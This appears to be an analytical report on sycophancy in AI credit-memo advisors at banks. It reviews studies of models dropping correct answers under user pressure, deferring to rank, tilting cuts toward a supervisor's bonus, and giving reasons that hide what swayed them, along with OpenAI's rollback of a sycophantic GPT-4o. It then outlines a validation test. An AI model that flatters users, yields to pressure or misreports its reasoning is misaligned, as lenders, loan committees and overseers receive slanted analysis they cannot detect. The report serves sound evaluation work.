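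Yang and colleagues use only the harmful flips when they run this test on newer models, because a change toward the truth is "not clearly an error". But such a change may not be justified, since a model that accepts a correction because of an invented citation would probably accept a false claim for the same reason. *FIGS* (2026), which presents a rival test, criticizes SycEval for giving the same label to a model that yields without evidence and to one that corrects itself after a valid challenge. SycEval also misses faults that leave the final answer unchanged, such as unearned praise or lighter scrutiny of the user's assumptions. For example, a credit memo can easily contain both a correct debt ratio and an assumption about sales that nobody questioned.

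Small changes in wording can affect the result as much as the choice of model. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that some of SycEval's objections named an answer and others did not. They added the missing versions and ran them on three small open models. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that followed the user by 14 to 50 percentage points. On the financial questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same weakness, scoring 72% after a bare objection and 45% after one that named an alternative, but GPT-5.2 did not. Bank staff who dispute a figure usually have another figure in mind, so a test that uses only "are you sure?" will overstate how well many advisors resist pressure.

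### An enthusiastic investor

*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) provides the best evidence against a general tendency to please users in finance. Powdthavee ran 3,360 conversations in which seven models advised on twelve investments, some sound, some risky and some fraudulent. Half the investors asked for an honest assessment, and half were already keen to invest. Enthusiasm did not weaken the warnings about fraud, which averaged 4.64 out of 5 for keen investors and 4.57 for neutral ones. When the investors then pressed their case, the models switched to endorsing the investment in fewer than 3 of every 1,000 observations.

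Powdthavee also asked 1,201 members of the public to play the adviser. They endorsed 13% to 14% of the fraudulent investments before anyone pressed them, whereas the models endorsed none. This comparison matters because a bank without an AI advisor would rely on a person, who may also give in to pressure. But a credit officer would presumably do better than these lay participants.

GPT-4o mini did much worse than the average. Its warnings started out strong but weakened by 2.3 points on the five-point scale after a single push, enough to turn a clear warning into a mild one. Claude and Gemini models gave slightly stronger warnings under the same pressure.

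The fraudulent schemes also had features that a model can recognise, such as mathematically impossible returns, but most bad loans go to honest companies with weak prospects. The warnings eroded about as much for the obvious frauds as for the subtler ones, although Powdthavee had predicted that models would give way more when the signs of trouble were fainter. That is mildly reassuring, but even the subtlest scheme was a fraud, so the result is only weak evidence of how models would advise on a loan to a trucking company whose margins have slipped.

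### Rank and personal stakes

In a credit department, the person who disagrees with an advisor may be a junior analyst or the head of lending. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) tested whether rank affects how models respond to disagreement in an audit, using twelve configurations of eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model played a senior associate estimating an allowance, which is money a company sets aside for losses such as unpaid bills. In one case, management had recorded $850,000 and the audit team expected about $1.95 million. After the model gave its own estimate, someone told it, without evidence, that the figure was too high or too low.

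The opinion of the engagement partner, who leads the audit, significantly shifted the average estimate in nine of the twelve configurations. The opinions of a colleague of equal rank and a reviewer from another firm each did so in seven. The partner's opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimate by about a quarter of the gap between management's figure and the team's, or roughly $275,000 in a case like the one above. GPT-6 Astra's estimate barely changed, whoever gave the opinion.

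The client's finance chief, who would benefit from a lower allowance, had much less success persuading the models. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never lowered their estimates for him in any configuration, though Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in about a third of trials. The GPT-6 models and Opus also yielded only toward the more cautious figure, regardless of who was pressing them. When the partner or the finance chief hinted at a promotion or a job, the models changed their estimates less, and they often cited the hint as a threat to independence in their written reasons.

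A lender who wants her deal approved is a colleague, like the partner in Wang's study, and also has a stake in the answer, like the finance chief. Wang tested these two factors separately, and the results suggest that the stake matters more than membership of the firm, because the outside reviewer, who had no stake, swayed the models about as much as an insider did. If that holds in banks, the best current models may resist an openly self-interested lender but defer to a credit officer who sounds neutral and is wrong. However, Wang's models played auditors, who are professionally expected to be cautious. An advisor instructed to help lenders write proposals might behave quite differently.

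So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, studied an insider who had a stake but never expressed a view, and still found an effect. They asked eight models how much a company should cut from research or marketing. A document in the file showed that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. Two sentences in the instructions told the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

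When the forecast fell just short of the target, models that reported to the chief executive increased their recommended cuts by 8.1 percentage points of the budget. Models that reported to the auditor increased them by 4.3 points, so reporting to the chief executive added about 3.8 points. That difference is only marginally significant, but it disappeared for an equipment purchase that could not affect the bonus, which supports the paper's interpretation. In a follow-up, the models responded about three times as strongly when the bonus went to their own supervisor as when it went to another executive.

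Comparing a neutral prompt with one that states the user's view would miss this bias completely, because the user never says what she wants. An AI advisor in a bank would be in the same position if its standing instructions described it as supporting the commercial lending team and it could see the team's targets. So and Imas found that telling the models that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence the recommendation cut the effect by 81%, whereas a general request to consider all stakeholders did almost nothing. They tested older models, and those from Google and Anthropic did not show the bias. The newer models that Wang tested readily flagged a reward offered to themselves, but nobody has tested them on a reward for their boss.

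In both experiments, the models' stated reasons were a poor guide to what had influenced them. Wang found that a revised estimate usually came with a new calculation from the case file and in most cases didn't mention the person who had objected. So and Imas found that models sometimes mentioned the bonus openly, but often as a business reason for the cut rather than as a conflict of interest. A committee that reads only the final memo could mistake either kind of reasoning for impartial analysis.

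### Newer models and longer conversations

Results for models released since mid-2026 depend heavily on how long the user persists. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, though with slightly more "wet blanket" replies. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), another language model then played a stubborn, mistaken user who argued with Sonnet 5 for up to 25 turns, making a new argument each time. The questions contained false assumptions, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. Sonnet 5 asserted the false claim as true on 42% of the questions within five turns and on 74% within 25. The rate rose from 25% to 65% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 51% to 97% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates include questions on which the model did not state the right answer at the start (at most 8% for these commercial models).

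Both findings can be true, since a model can improve on its predecessor and still give way to a persistent user. For a bank, the rise between five and 25 turns is more useful, because most of the financial experiments stopped after one or two pushes and so probably understate what happens when a lender works on a memo all afternoon. But few lenders would defend one false claim for 25 turns. They are more likely to ask for a series of small changes, each of them reasonable, that gradually remove the doubts from the memo, and SPINE doesn't test this kind of pressure.

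Tang and colleagues analysed cases in which they could read the model's reasoning. In 50% to 89% of these cases, the reasoning still contained the correct position when the model abandoned it in its answer. A bank with access to the reasoning could therefore catch some failures that are not visible in the answer.

AI advisors may be less sycophantic in work settings. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found moderate to high sycophancy in Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus when users described their conflicts with other people, and the least in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Many of the models were less sycophantic about conflicts at work than about personal ones. But these users were asking for sympathy and advice, and a model that responds well to a quarrel with a colleague may still accept a bad sales forecast.

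### The pressures that matter most in a bank

This evidence suggests that a bank should worry most about the profiles, remembered preferences and standing instructions its AI advisor has before the lender types anything. These affect every answer and can do harm even when nobody behaves badly. The next concern is a colleague who proposes a specific figure, which moved several models far more than a bare objection did. Persistent pressure may be worse than either, but the evidence for that comes from general knowledge questions, not finance. A simple "I think that's wrong" seems to be the least dangerous pressure, although it is one of the easiest to test.

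This ranking is based on the size of the effect per conversation, but the harm to a bank also depends on how often each pressure occurs. A pressure that reduces accuracy by 40 points but appears in 1% of conversations lowers overall accuracy by 0.4 points, while one that reduces it by five points but appears in half of conversations lowers overall accuracy by 2.5 points. These experiments can't show how often each pressure occurs, because researchers or language models wrote the users' messages. Powdthavee's study had human participants, but they played advisers, not people asking for advice.

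The experiments also don't test the bank's central case, in which a loan officer with a stake in the deal spends hours working on a credit memo with an advisor. Wang measured the effect of rank with a single push, and So and Imas measured the effect of a superior's stake without any conversation. A bank can't fill this gap by asking its staff whether the advisor is good. *High-Stakes Personalization* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which users preferred AI investment advisors with outgoing personalities even when those advisors gave worse advice. The bank's chat logs would be a better source, since they record what lenders tell the advisor about a deal and how its drafts change afterwards.

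## What ordinary validation would see and miss

Banks' usual tests would probably miss a sycophantic AI advisor because they do not vary what the user claims to believe. Many banks do not validate their advisors at all.

### How banks treat AI assistants

Xiao (2026) reported how 13 banks handle language models in *The do-it-all machine*, published four days before the agencies withdrew the 2011 guidance. Only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated the models by default. The rest, including Citi and JPMorgan, decided based on risk. Thirteen banks are a small sample, and a bank that decides based on risk may well validate an advisor that drafts credit memos. But according to a later Risk.net opinion article, *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* (2026), most banks skipped validation for Microsoft's Copilot and similar assistants because they classed them as productivity tools.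 That label fits when a lender uses the assistant to tidy emails, but the lender can also use it to argue for a loan.

A bank can test how its AI advisor answers the questions its lenders ask, even though it cannot test everything the underlying foundation model might do. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that suppliers build into many products. The article quotes the head of AI at a large global bank, who thinks nobody should try to validate one: "You cannot validate a foundation model." Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, argues roughly for testing the advisor. He concedes that foundation models are hard to validate in the traditional sense, but he wants banks to treat each application built on one as a model and validate it before use. The dangers he stresses are hallucination, meaning invented facts, and opacity.

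The article also predicts that supervisors will eventually write guidance for generative AI by codifying what careful banks already do, as they did in 2011. If so, any fault these banks don't test for now could also be missing from the next standard.

Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, who worked at Wells Fargo but wrote in a personal capacity, describe such validation in detail in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025). They arrange their tests under the components of the 2011 guidance, and their examples include a chatbot that summarises research for credit memos. The main new risks they identify are hallucination and toxicity, meaning offensive or inappropriate language. None of their listed tests compares answers with and without the user's opinion. The paper appeared a month before the GPT-4o episode made sycophancy widely known, so some banks may have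 added such a test since.

### Conceptual soundness when the supplier keeps the records

A reviewer who wanted to know why an advisor agrees with its users would first ask which example answers the developers trained it on, which answers the reward model scored highly, and how much weight each reward carried. The supplier usually discloses none of this. Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept that suppliers share few details, and they direct reviewers to the published literature on the model, the bank's reasons for choosing it, its settings, and the wording of its prompts.

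In ordinary validation, the literature review is the step most likely to turn up sycophancy, since there is plenty of research on it. But validators can list sycophancy as a known limitation of language models without measuring it in the bank's own advisor. A lender who reads that the advisor "may agree with users" can't tell whether it does so in one answer in a hundred or one in three.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also suggest tracing each fact in an answer to its source. This would show where a debt ratio came from, but not why the advisor described a fall in sales as temporary or left out a filing with evidence to the contrary.

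The bank controls the advisor's standing instructions, its memory of each lender and the documents it can search. In the financial experiments, this kind of background information had large effects. A reviewer can therefore ask useful questions without seeing any training data, such as why the advisor needs to know a lender's sales target. This weakens the supplier's secrecy as a reason to skip this part of the review.

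### Outcomes analysis when advice has no outcome

Outcomes analysis works much better for a default model than for a credit memo. One loan's outcome is poor evidence of whether its memo's argument was good, because most borrowers repay, including many whom the bank should have refused. If slanted memos raised the default rate from 2% to 3%, the bank would need about 3,800 loans with slanted memos and another 3,800 with unslanted ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. It would also have to know which memos were slanted. By the time the loans matured, the supplier would probably have replaced the AI advisor several times.

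A bank without outcome data may score the advisor against its staff's decisions, which is worse than having no score. If loan officers are right on 85% of yes-or-no questions and an honest advisor is right on 87%, with unrelated mistakes, the two will agree on about 76% of questions. An advisor that simply repeats the officer's view will agree on 100% but be right on only 85%, so the bank would prefer the less accurate advisor. In practice, officers and advisors tend to find the same questions hard, which would narrow the gap in agreement but not reverse the ranking.

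Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose better substitutes. For an advisor that searches documents before answering, they measure how many of its statements the documents support and how closely the answer fits the question. A sycophantic answer can do well on both. If a lender asks for evidence that a fall in sales is temporary, the advisor can accurately quote the borrower's management calling it temporary. The documents support every statement, and the answer fits the question closely because the question was one-sided. For summaries, they also check whether the text includes all the key points. That check could expose a missing fact, such as the loss of the borrower's largest customer, as long as whoever lists the key points has not seen the lender's question.

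Their hallucination tests can miss sycophancy in a similar way. One method gives the model the same prompt repeatedly and treats inconsistent answers as a sign that it is making things up. If the prompt contains the lender's mistaken view, an advisor that always agrees will be wrong every time but score well because its answers are consistent. Another method has a model pick out the key facts in an answer, write a question about each and answer those questions separately. This might catch some sycophancy by accident, because the new questions may leave out the lender's opinion.

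Robustness testing comes closer to catching an advisor that agrees with its users. Validators alter a prompt without changing its meaning, such as by swapping in synonyms or adding spelling mistakes, and check that the answer's meaning stays the same. But adding "this covenant looks fine to me" changes the prompt's meaning, so the test as defined doesn't cover it, even though the remark shouldn't change the answer.

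### An advisor that passes at 87%

Neutral tests can also give a bank the wrong idea of how accurate its advisor is in use. Take GPT-5.2's scores from Zhao and colleagues, 87% on neutral prompts and 49% when the user's preferences favoured a wrong answer. Imagine that a bank requires at least 80% accuracy, tests an advisor like this on neutral questions, and approves it at 87%. If a fifth of lenders' real questions lean the wrong way, the accuracy in use is

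**0.8 × 87% + 0.2 × 49% = 79.4%**

The advisor has passed a test that it would fail at the lenders' desks. Other shares give the following results.

| Share of questions that lean the wrong way | Accuracy in use | Share of all errors that come from those questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | None |
| One in ten | 83% | 30% |
| One in five | 79% | 50% |
| Two in five | 72% | 72% |

The last column matters more than the drop in accuracy. When one question in five leans the wrong way, those questions produce half of all errors, and these are the errors the lender is least likely to notice.

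The 49% is close to a worst case, and the one-in-five share is only an illustration.

Checking real answers would only partly close the gap between test and use. A monthly sample of 50 answers has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so a fall from 87% to 79% could easily be mistaken for chance variation. Higher accuracy with lenders who already lean toward the right answer would also hide part of the loss. Suppose a fifth of questions are neutral, a fifth lean toward the wrong answer, and three-fifths lean toward the right one, which raises accuracy on those to 95%. Overall accuracy is then 84%, only three points below the test result, even though the advisor still fails on about half of the questions that lean toward the wrong answer.

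### Ongoing monitoring and satisfied users

Once an advisor is in use, the easiest evidence to collect comes from its users. Bhattacharyya and colleagues list real-time user feedback among the measures a bank might monitor. A bank might also track how many drafts lenders accept without changes. Both measures are likely to improve if the advisor becomes more sycophantic.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how people rate agreeable answers in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being the person in a dispute whom members of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. Each then read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or sided with the forum. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight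 turns with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the sycophantic AI 6% to 9% more, depending on the measure, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The live chats also changed their judgement. People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than the others, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

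Participants also did not seem to notice the sycophancy. Fortune (2026) reported that they rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies as about equally objective, and Cheng and colleagues found that people often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest". A bank that asks lenders in a survey whether their advisor is impartial could therefore miss the problem as easily as one that asks whether they like it.

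Ratings of advice about a quarrel with a friend may not predict how a lender would rate an advisor, because a lender has professional reasons to want the truth. The comparison also included only endorsement and disapproval, with no neutral reply, so part of the difference in ratings may reflect a dislike of criticism. Still, a lender who wants her deal approved also has a reason to prefer agreement, and she may not learn for years that the advice behind a bad loan was poor. Until then, her ratings will mostly reflect how useful and pleasant she finds the advisor.

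A typical monitoring plan makes matters worse because it sets a minimum for each measure and calls for action only when performance falls below it. If a supplier's update makes the advisor more agreeable and the share of drafts accepted without changes rises from 70% to 80%, the plan triggers no alert, and the bank may report the rise as a success. An unexplained jump in approval should also prompt a check.

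Few banks are well placed to carry one out. WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models* reports on a 2026 study of model risk management at 44 banks by Risk.net's benchmarking arm. A third of the banks kept no logs for their generative AI models, and about half kept logs but used them mainly for audits or for investigations after something had gone wrong. Only one firm, a specialist European lender, said it recorded and reviewed every prompt and output. Without the prompt, a reviewer can see that a memo is optimistic but can't tell whether the user's remarks made it so.

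In the same study, only one bank in five uses tools to formally monitor whether human review of AI output works, according to WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls*. Monitoring is more common among the largest banks, where four of the six that answered track measures such as escalations and errors detected. These measures count how often reviewers object to the AI's output. A more sycophantic advisor gives its reviewer less to object to, so escalations fall and the output appears to have improved.

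### How OpenAI released a sycophantic model

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company missed the fault, even with far more access to the model than any bank would have.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

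Before release, OpenAI put the model through several kinds of checks:

- **Offline evaluations:** sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good.
- **A/B tests:** a small number of users received the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. They seemed to like it.
- **Safety evaluations:** these could block a release, but they focused mostly on harm by malicious users.
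- **Hands-on testing:** experienced model designers talked to the model at length. Some were worried about a change in its tone and style, and some said that it "felt" slightly off.

None of the evaluations required for release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed this risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, but that work had not become part of the release process. The company therefore had to weigh good test results against the unease of a few experts. It went with the test results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

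The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and described the model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

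In supervisors' terms, this was a failure of effective challenge. The testers had the expertise. They were model designers at the company that wanted to release the model, so they were not as independent as a bank's validators should be, but some of them reported their doubts anyway. They did not have the standing to get the model changed. OpenAI's main reform addressed this with a commitment to treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is an expert's impression and the A/B tests look good. The company also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned a trial phase for volunteers, and promised to publish known limitations with each update.

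The testers' case was weak, though. Nobody had identified the fault as sycophancy, and a manager who stopped every release that felt slightly off would release very little. A sycophancy test might have turned the testers' unease into a number that a manager could weigh against the favourable ones. Without such a test, giving the testers more authority would have helped less.

The episode also suggests that more disclosure by suppliers would not solve the problem for banks. OpenAI knew the training data, the rewards and their weights, and still did not foresee how the changes would combine. A bank that only read the same documents would probably have done no better; it would have had to test the model's behaviour.

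A bank that monitored its advisor quarterly could also have missed the sycophantic version altogether, because it was in general use for less than a week. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It did not announce the sycophantic one in advance, and it admitted that it had said too little about the changes in its release notes. When an advisor changes this often, an annual validation covers only one of its versions.

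User feedback favoured the agreeable model in training and in the A/B tests, but helped to expose it after the release. People will complain about flattery blatant enough to annoy them, and a bank's staff would probably report it too, but a sales forecast that is slightly too generous to a borrower the lender already likes will not draw complaints.

In its first account, OpenAI promised more personalisation and more user control over how ChatGPT behaves, but these remedies could work against the aim of reducing sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledged in its second account that a user's stored memory can sometimes make sycophancy worse, which fits the later experiments with user profiles. A bank should therefore test a personalised advisor with personalisation switched on.

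### Existing tools that could find the fault

Validators already know several techniques that would expose sycophancy if they pointed them at it.

Sensitivity analysis, which the British principles already list, is the most promising. Garcia-Lorite, of the Spanish bank BBVA, and Merino, of the insurer VidaCaixa, adapt it to language models in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026). They give a model the same prompt many times, count how often each answer comes up, then change the prompt and count again. One kind of change they suggest is a "plausible" user interaction, which could easily include a lender's opinion. The method needs only the model's answers, so it works on a rented advisor.

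One of their measures of the shift is the total variation distance. To calculate it, a validator adds up the changes in each answer's share, ignoring the signs, and halves the total. If an advisor calls a borrower's cash flow adequate in 60% of tries and weak in 40%, and the lender's remark changes this to 85% and 15%, the distance is (0.25 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.25. The distance ranges from zero, when the remark leaves the shares unchanged, to one, when no answer appears in both sets.

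Garcia-Lorite and Merino caution that their measures show how much behaviour changed, not whether the change was desirable. A distance of 0.25 could be a justified update if the lender had supplied new accounts. Another drawback is that every variation needs many repetitions. Asking 200 questions in two versions, 20 times per version, produces 8,000 answers, more than a validation team could read. According to Risk.net's *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely* (2026), almost a third of the banks in the benchmarking study have automated part of their generative AI testing, so some of them could handle that volume.

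A bank could get a result with less work from tests it already runs. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend sorting test cases into groups to find those where a model performs badly. Validators normally group cases by topic or by features of the language. If the test set included questions in which the user states a view, validators could instead group cases by whether the user states one, and an advisor like the one in the example would score 87% in one group and 49% in the other.

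Benchmarking can help too, as long as the benchmark's input excludes the lender's opinion. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest comparing an advisor's summaries with those of a simpler program that only copies sentences from the source. They suggest this to test whether the advisor's extra complexity is worthwhile, but the lender's enthusiasm also can't affect the simpler program's summaries. If the two summaries differ more when the lender has expressed a view, a validator has a reason to look closer.

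Limits on use can reduce sycophancy even at a bank that has never measured it. Krishan Kumar Sharma recommends a library of approved prompts. A form that asks for the borrower's accounts and the terms of the loan, with no space for comments, would keep the lender's opinion out of the first draft. But it would not control what the lender types next unless the bank also blocked free conversation, which would remove much of what makes an advisor useful. Warning notices are a weaker limit. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. The first group rated the reply lower, but the sycophantic reply influenced both groups about equally.

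The people who know these techniques may never get to apply them to an advisor. More institutions now record AI systems in inventories separate from their other models, according to a 2026 survey by the industry association ProSight. Respondents at banks of all sizes also said they had too few staff for model risk work. Most of the banks in Risk.net's study have set up committees to govern AI, but responsibility is fragmented, so it may be unclear who should test the advisor.

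## What a sycophancy test would need to satisfy the standards

A bank can build an adequate sycophancy test from its own closed loan files, using statistics that most validation teams already know. The test mainly takes credit experts' time, because they have to settle the right answers before the advisor sees the questions. In the United States the test would be voluntary, since the Federal Reserve and OCC left generative AI out of the guidance they issued with the FDIC in April 2026, but the wording of that guidance still gives a good outline of a test.

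| Step | What the testers do | Wording in the 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State what the advisor is for and what happens if it gives way | "a clear statement of purpose" |
| 2 | Build paired questions from the bank's own work, with answers that outside experts fix in advance | "tailored to actual use" |
| 3 | Vary the pressure on the advisor | "data quality, relevance, and inputs" |
| 4 | Include cases where the user is right or brings real evidence | "performs as intended" |
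| 5 | Grade blind, and check any AI grader against people | "a critical and objective challenge" |
| 6 | Report harmful flips, missed justified updates and unacknowledged shifts separately | "identifies model limitations and errors" |
| 7 | Set limits by materiality, name who can block release, and retest after changes | "frequency and scope of model changes" |

### What a bank can borrow

Researchers have published several sycophancy tests that anyone can run. *PARROT* (2025) presents one and describes another, Syco-bench, which separately checks whether a model picks the user's side, mirrors the user's views, favours ideas because of who holds them, and accepts delusions. Scores on the four parts correlate at less than 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match, so a bank that used the test would need to run all four. According to Gupta and colleagues, SYCON-Bench counts how many rounds of objection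 a model withstands before it concedes.

Such tests can help a bank choose between suppliers, but they can't replace the bank's own tests. Their questions rarely resemble credit work, and some lack a neutral prompt. In one benchmark that Yang and colleagues used, the user describes a background and some core beliefs, and the model chooses between two positions on an argument. The score is how often the model picks the user's position, so it also counts cases where the model would have picked that position anyway.

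Developers can also train their models on public questions, deliberately or not. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, started a programme that keeps its test data away from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The programme begins with models that interpret images, so it won't help with credit memos soon. But a bank can likewise keep its own test questions from the supplier.

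NIST has also drafted general advice on testing language models. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until the end of March 2026, proposes voluntary practices meant to make tests valid, transparent and reproducible. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that accuracy is necessary but insufficient, and that testers should measure reliability too. An advisor that is accurate until the lender gives an opinion has the kind of reliability problem that a test of accuracy alone could miss.

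The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework adapts NIST's broader framework for the financial sector. More than 100 financial institutions helped develop its 230 control objectives, which cover subjects including validation, monitoring and suppliers, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Banks do not have to follow it, as Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) notes, but its reference guide gives examples of "effective evidence" that a control works. KPMG lists the 2011 guidance, which the agencies have withdrawn, among the framework's sources.

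Neither NIST's testing advice nor the financial framework appears to mention sycophancy. A bank could include a sycophancy test under headings in either one, such as validation, but neither would lead it to write one. In July, an international network of government AI institutes, NAAIMES (2026), published a best-practice document on evaluation, but it excludes how to build a test and interpret the results, the two tasks a bank would most need help with.

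### Purpose, questions and right answers

Suppose a bank rents an AI assistant that its 400 commercial lenders use to draft credit memos. The validators first state its purpose, which is to draft the financial analysis of loans to companies for a committee that decides whether to lend. They then state the harm they fear, which is that the assistant repeats a lender's mistaken view and the committee approves a loan it would have refused. Morrison Foerster reports that under the OCC's examiner framework a bank may also document what a system is not designed to do, who may use it, and when it needs human review or suspension. Here, the bank might rule out using the assistant to recommend loan approvals.

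The statement determines what the test covers. If the memo is meant to analyse cash flow, the questions should be about cash flow and use the kinds of documents that lenders upload. The validators draw loan files at random from the past three years and write one question for each, such as whether the borrower's cash flow, excluding a one-off property sale, covers its debt payments at least 1.25 times.

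Two credit officers from outside the lending division then answer every question independently, without seeing the original memo or the assistant's answer. A third settles disagreements. If the three can't agree, the question has no reliable answer and belongs in a different kind of test. The officers fix the answers in advance because a fluent draft can persuade a grader that a doubtful treatment of the property sale is reasonable.

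The mistaken views also need to be chosen carefully. A bank can collect mistakes its lenders really made, from chat logs or from files where its loan reviewers overruled the lenders, instead of using near-worst-case profiles like those Zhao and colleagues used. The user-view prompt might then read, "I've been through the accounts and coverage is comfortably above 1.25."

### Pressures and fair controls

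The bank tests five kinds of pressure on each file:

- **A stated opinion:** the lender gives her view along with the question.
- **A refutation:** the lender tells the assistant that its first answer is wrong.
- **Rank:** the same opinion comes from the head of lending.
- **Stored preferences:** the assistant's memory holds a profile of the lender, including how she likes to treat one-off items.
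- **A long conversation:** the lender returns to the point over ten turns, with a new argument each time.

Each version should differ from its comparison in only one respect, which is hard to achieve. For example, SycEval's inconsistent naming of alternative answers also distorted its comparison of objections made before and after a model's reply. When Gupta and colleagues corrected this in five comparisons, the apparent effect of timing reversed in three. They also moved a routine formatting instruction from the objection to the original question. On the same 36 questions, this made one small model give way 19 percentage points more often and another about eight points less often. A bank that compares two suppliers with a single template could therefore choose the wrong one because of where it placed an instruction such as "answer yes or no".

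Testers should also run the assistant as lenders use it, with the bank's own standing instructions, document search and memory switched on. They should ask each question several times, because a tester who records only the most likely answer will miss the fault in an assistant that gives in to the user in 20% of runs. Gupta and colleagues ran every version of every question 20 times for this reason.

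The test also needs controls where changing the answer is correct, so that it doesn't reward an advisor for never changing its answer. In some, the lender states the correct view. In others, she supplies real evidence, such as audited accounts that replace the draft ones, and the experts set a second correct answer that takes the evidence into account. A third control adds a harmless profile to show whether extra text by itself lowers accuracy.

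*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou et al., 2026) shows what can happen without these controls. The researchers asked four small open models questions, then either insisted on a wrong answer or supplied a reference note that supported the right one. The models abandoned 17% to 74% of their correct answers when the researchers only insisted, and corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers when given the note. The note worked less well when the researchers presented it as the user's own claim.

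They then trained the models to resist pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, the training cut one model's rate of unsupported yielding by 33 percentage points, but also cut its rate of justified updates by 54 points. A tester who measured only yielding would have reported a success and missed that the assistant had become much worse at revising its answer for good reason, such as when a lender gives it new accounts. Shapira and colleagues also argue for measuring both behaviours, because the two seem to rely on some of the same internal parts of the model.

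### Grading and reporting

The grader should not know which prompt produced an answer, since a person who expects sycophancy will tend to find it. Phrases such as "as you noted" reveal the prompt, so somebody has to remove them before grading. A separate grader who sees the prompt can record whether the draft discloses that the lender's view influenced it.

A bank with thousands of answers to grade will probably use another language model to do it. Gupta and colleagues compared their AI grader with four people who labelled 48 answers without seeing the grader's labels. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the grader scored 0.70 against the people's majority view, and pairs of people averaged 0.63 with each other. The grader's score is reassuring, though the limited agreement among the people is slightly worrying.

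Forty-eight answers would be too few for a bank to check an AI grader's accuracy. If the grader got 43 of them (90%) right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 78% to 95%. Small error rates matter most when flips are rare. A grader that wrongly reports a flip in 3% of cases would report about nine flips in 300 answers from an assistant that never flipped. People should therefore read every flip the grader reports, as well as a random sample of the answers it passed.

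The report should give three figures separately. Harmful flips are a share of the questions that the assistant answered correctly on the neutral prompt. Missed justified updates are a share of the cases where the lender's evidence should have changed the answer. Unacknowledged shifts are the changed answers that don't mention the lender's influence. A pooled rate would depend on the mix of questions. In one of Gupta and colleagues' small models, naming an answer raised harmful flips from 19% to 44% and changes toward the truth from 12% to 78%. Including more questions that the model first got wrong would therefore raise its pooled rate and make it look more sycophantic.

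Zhao and colleagues sort answers into four groups by whether they are right and whether they acknowledge the user's influence. They consider a wrong answer that acknowledges the influence "near optimal", because the bank can at least observe and monitor the problem. That seems too generous for a credit memo, since the committee still doesn't have the right ratio.

### How many questions the test needs

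A paired test gets its information from the questions where the two answers differ in correctness. Suppose the lender's mistaken view turns 12% of all pairs from right to wrong, and chance variation turns 2% from wrong to right. Accuracy then falls by ten percentage points, and 14% of the pairs show a change. The standard sample-size formula for McNemar's test, which compares the two kinds of change, gives

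**n = (1.96 × √0.14 + 0.84 × √(0.14 − 0.10²))² / 0.10² ≈ 108 pairs**

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real ten-point drop, which is called the test's power.

The figure of 108 pairs is correct under its assumptions, but the 12% and 2% are guesses until the bank has run a pilot. The formula is also an approximation, and only about 15 of the 108 pairs would show a change. An exact version of the test suits such small numbers better. Its power with 108 pairs is about 78%, so 120 pairs would be safer.

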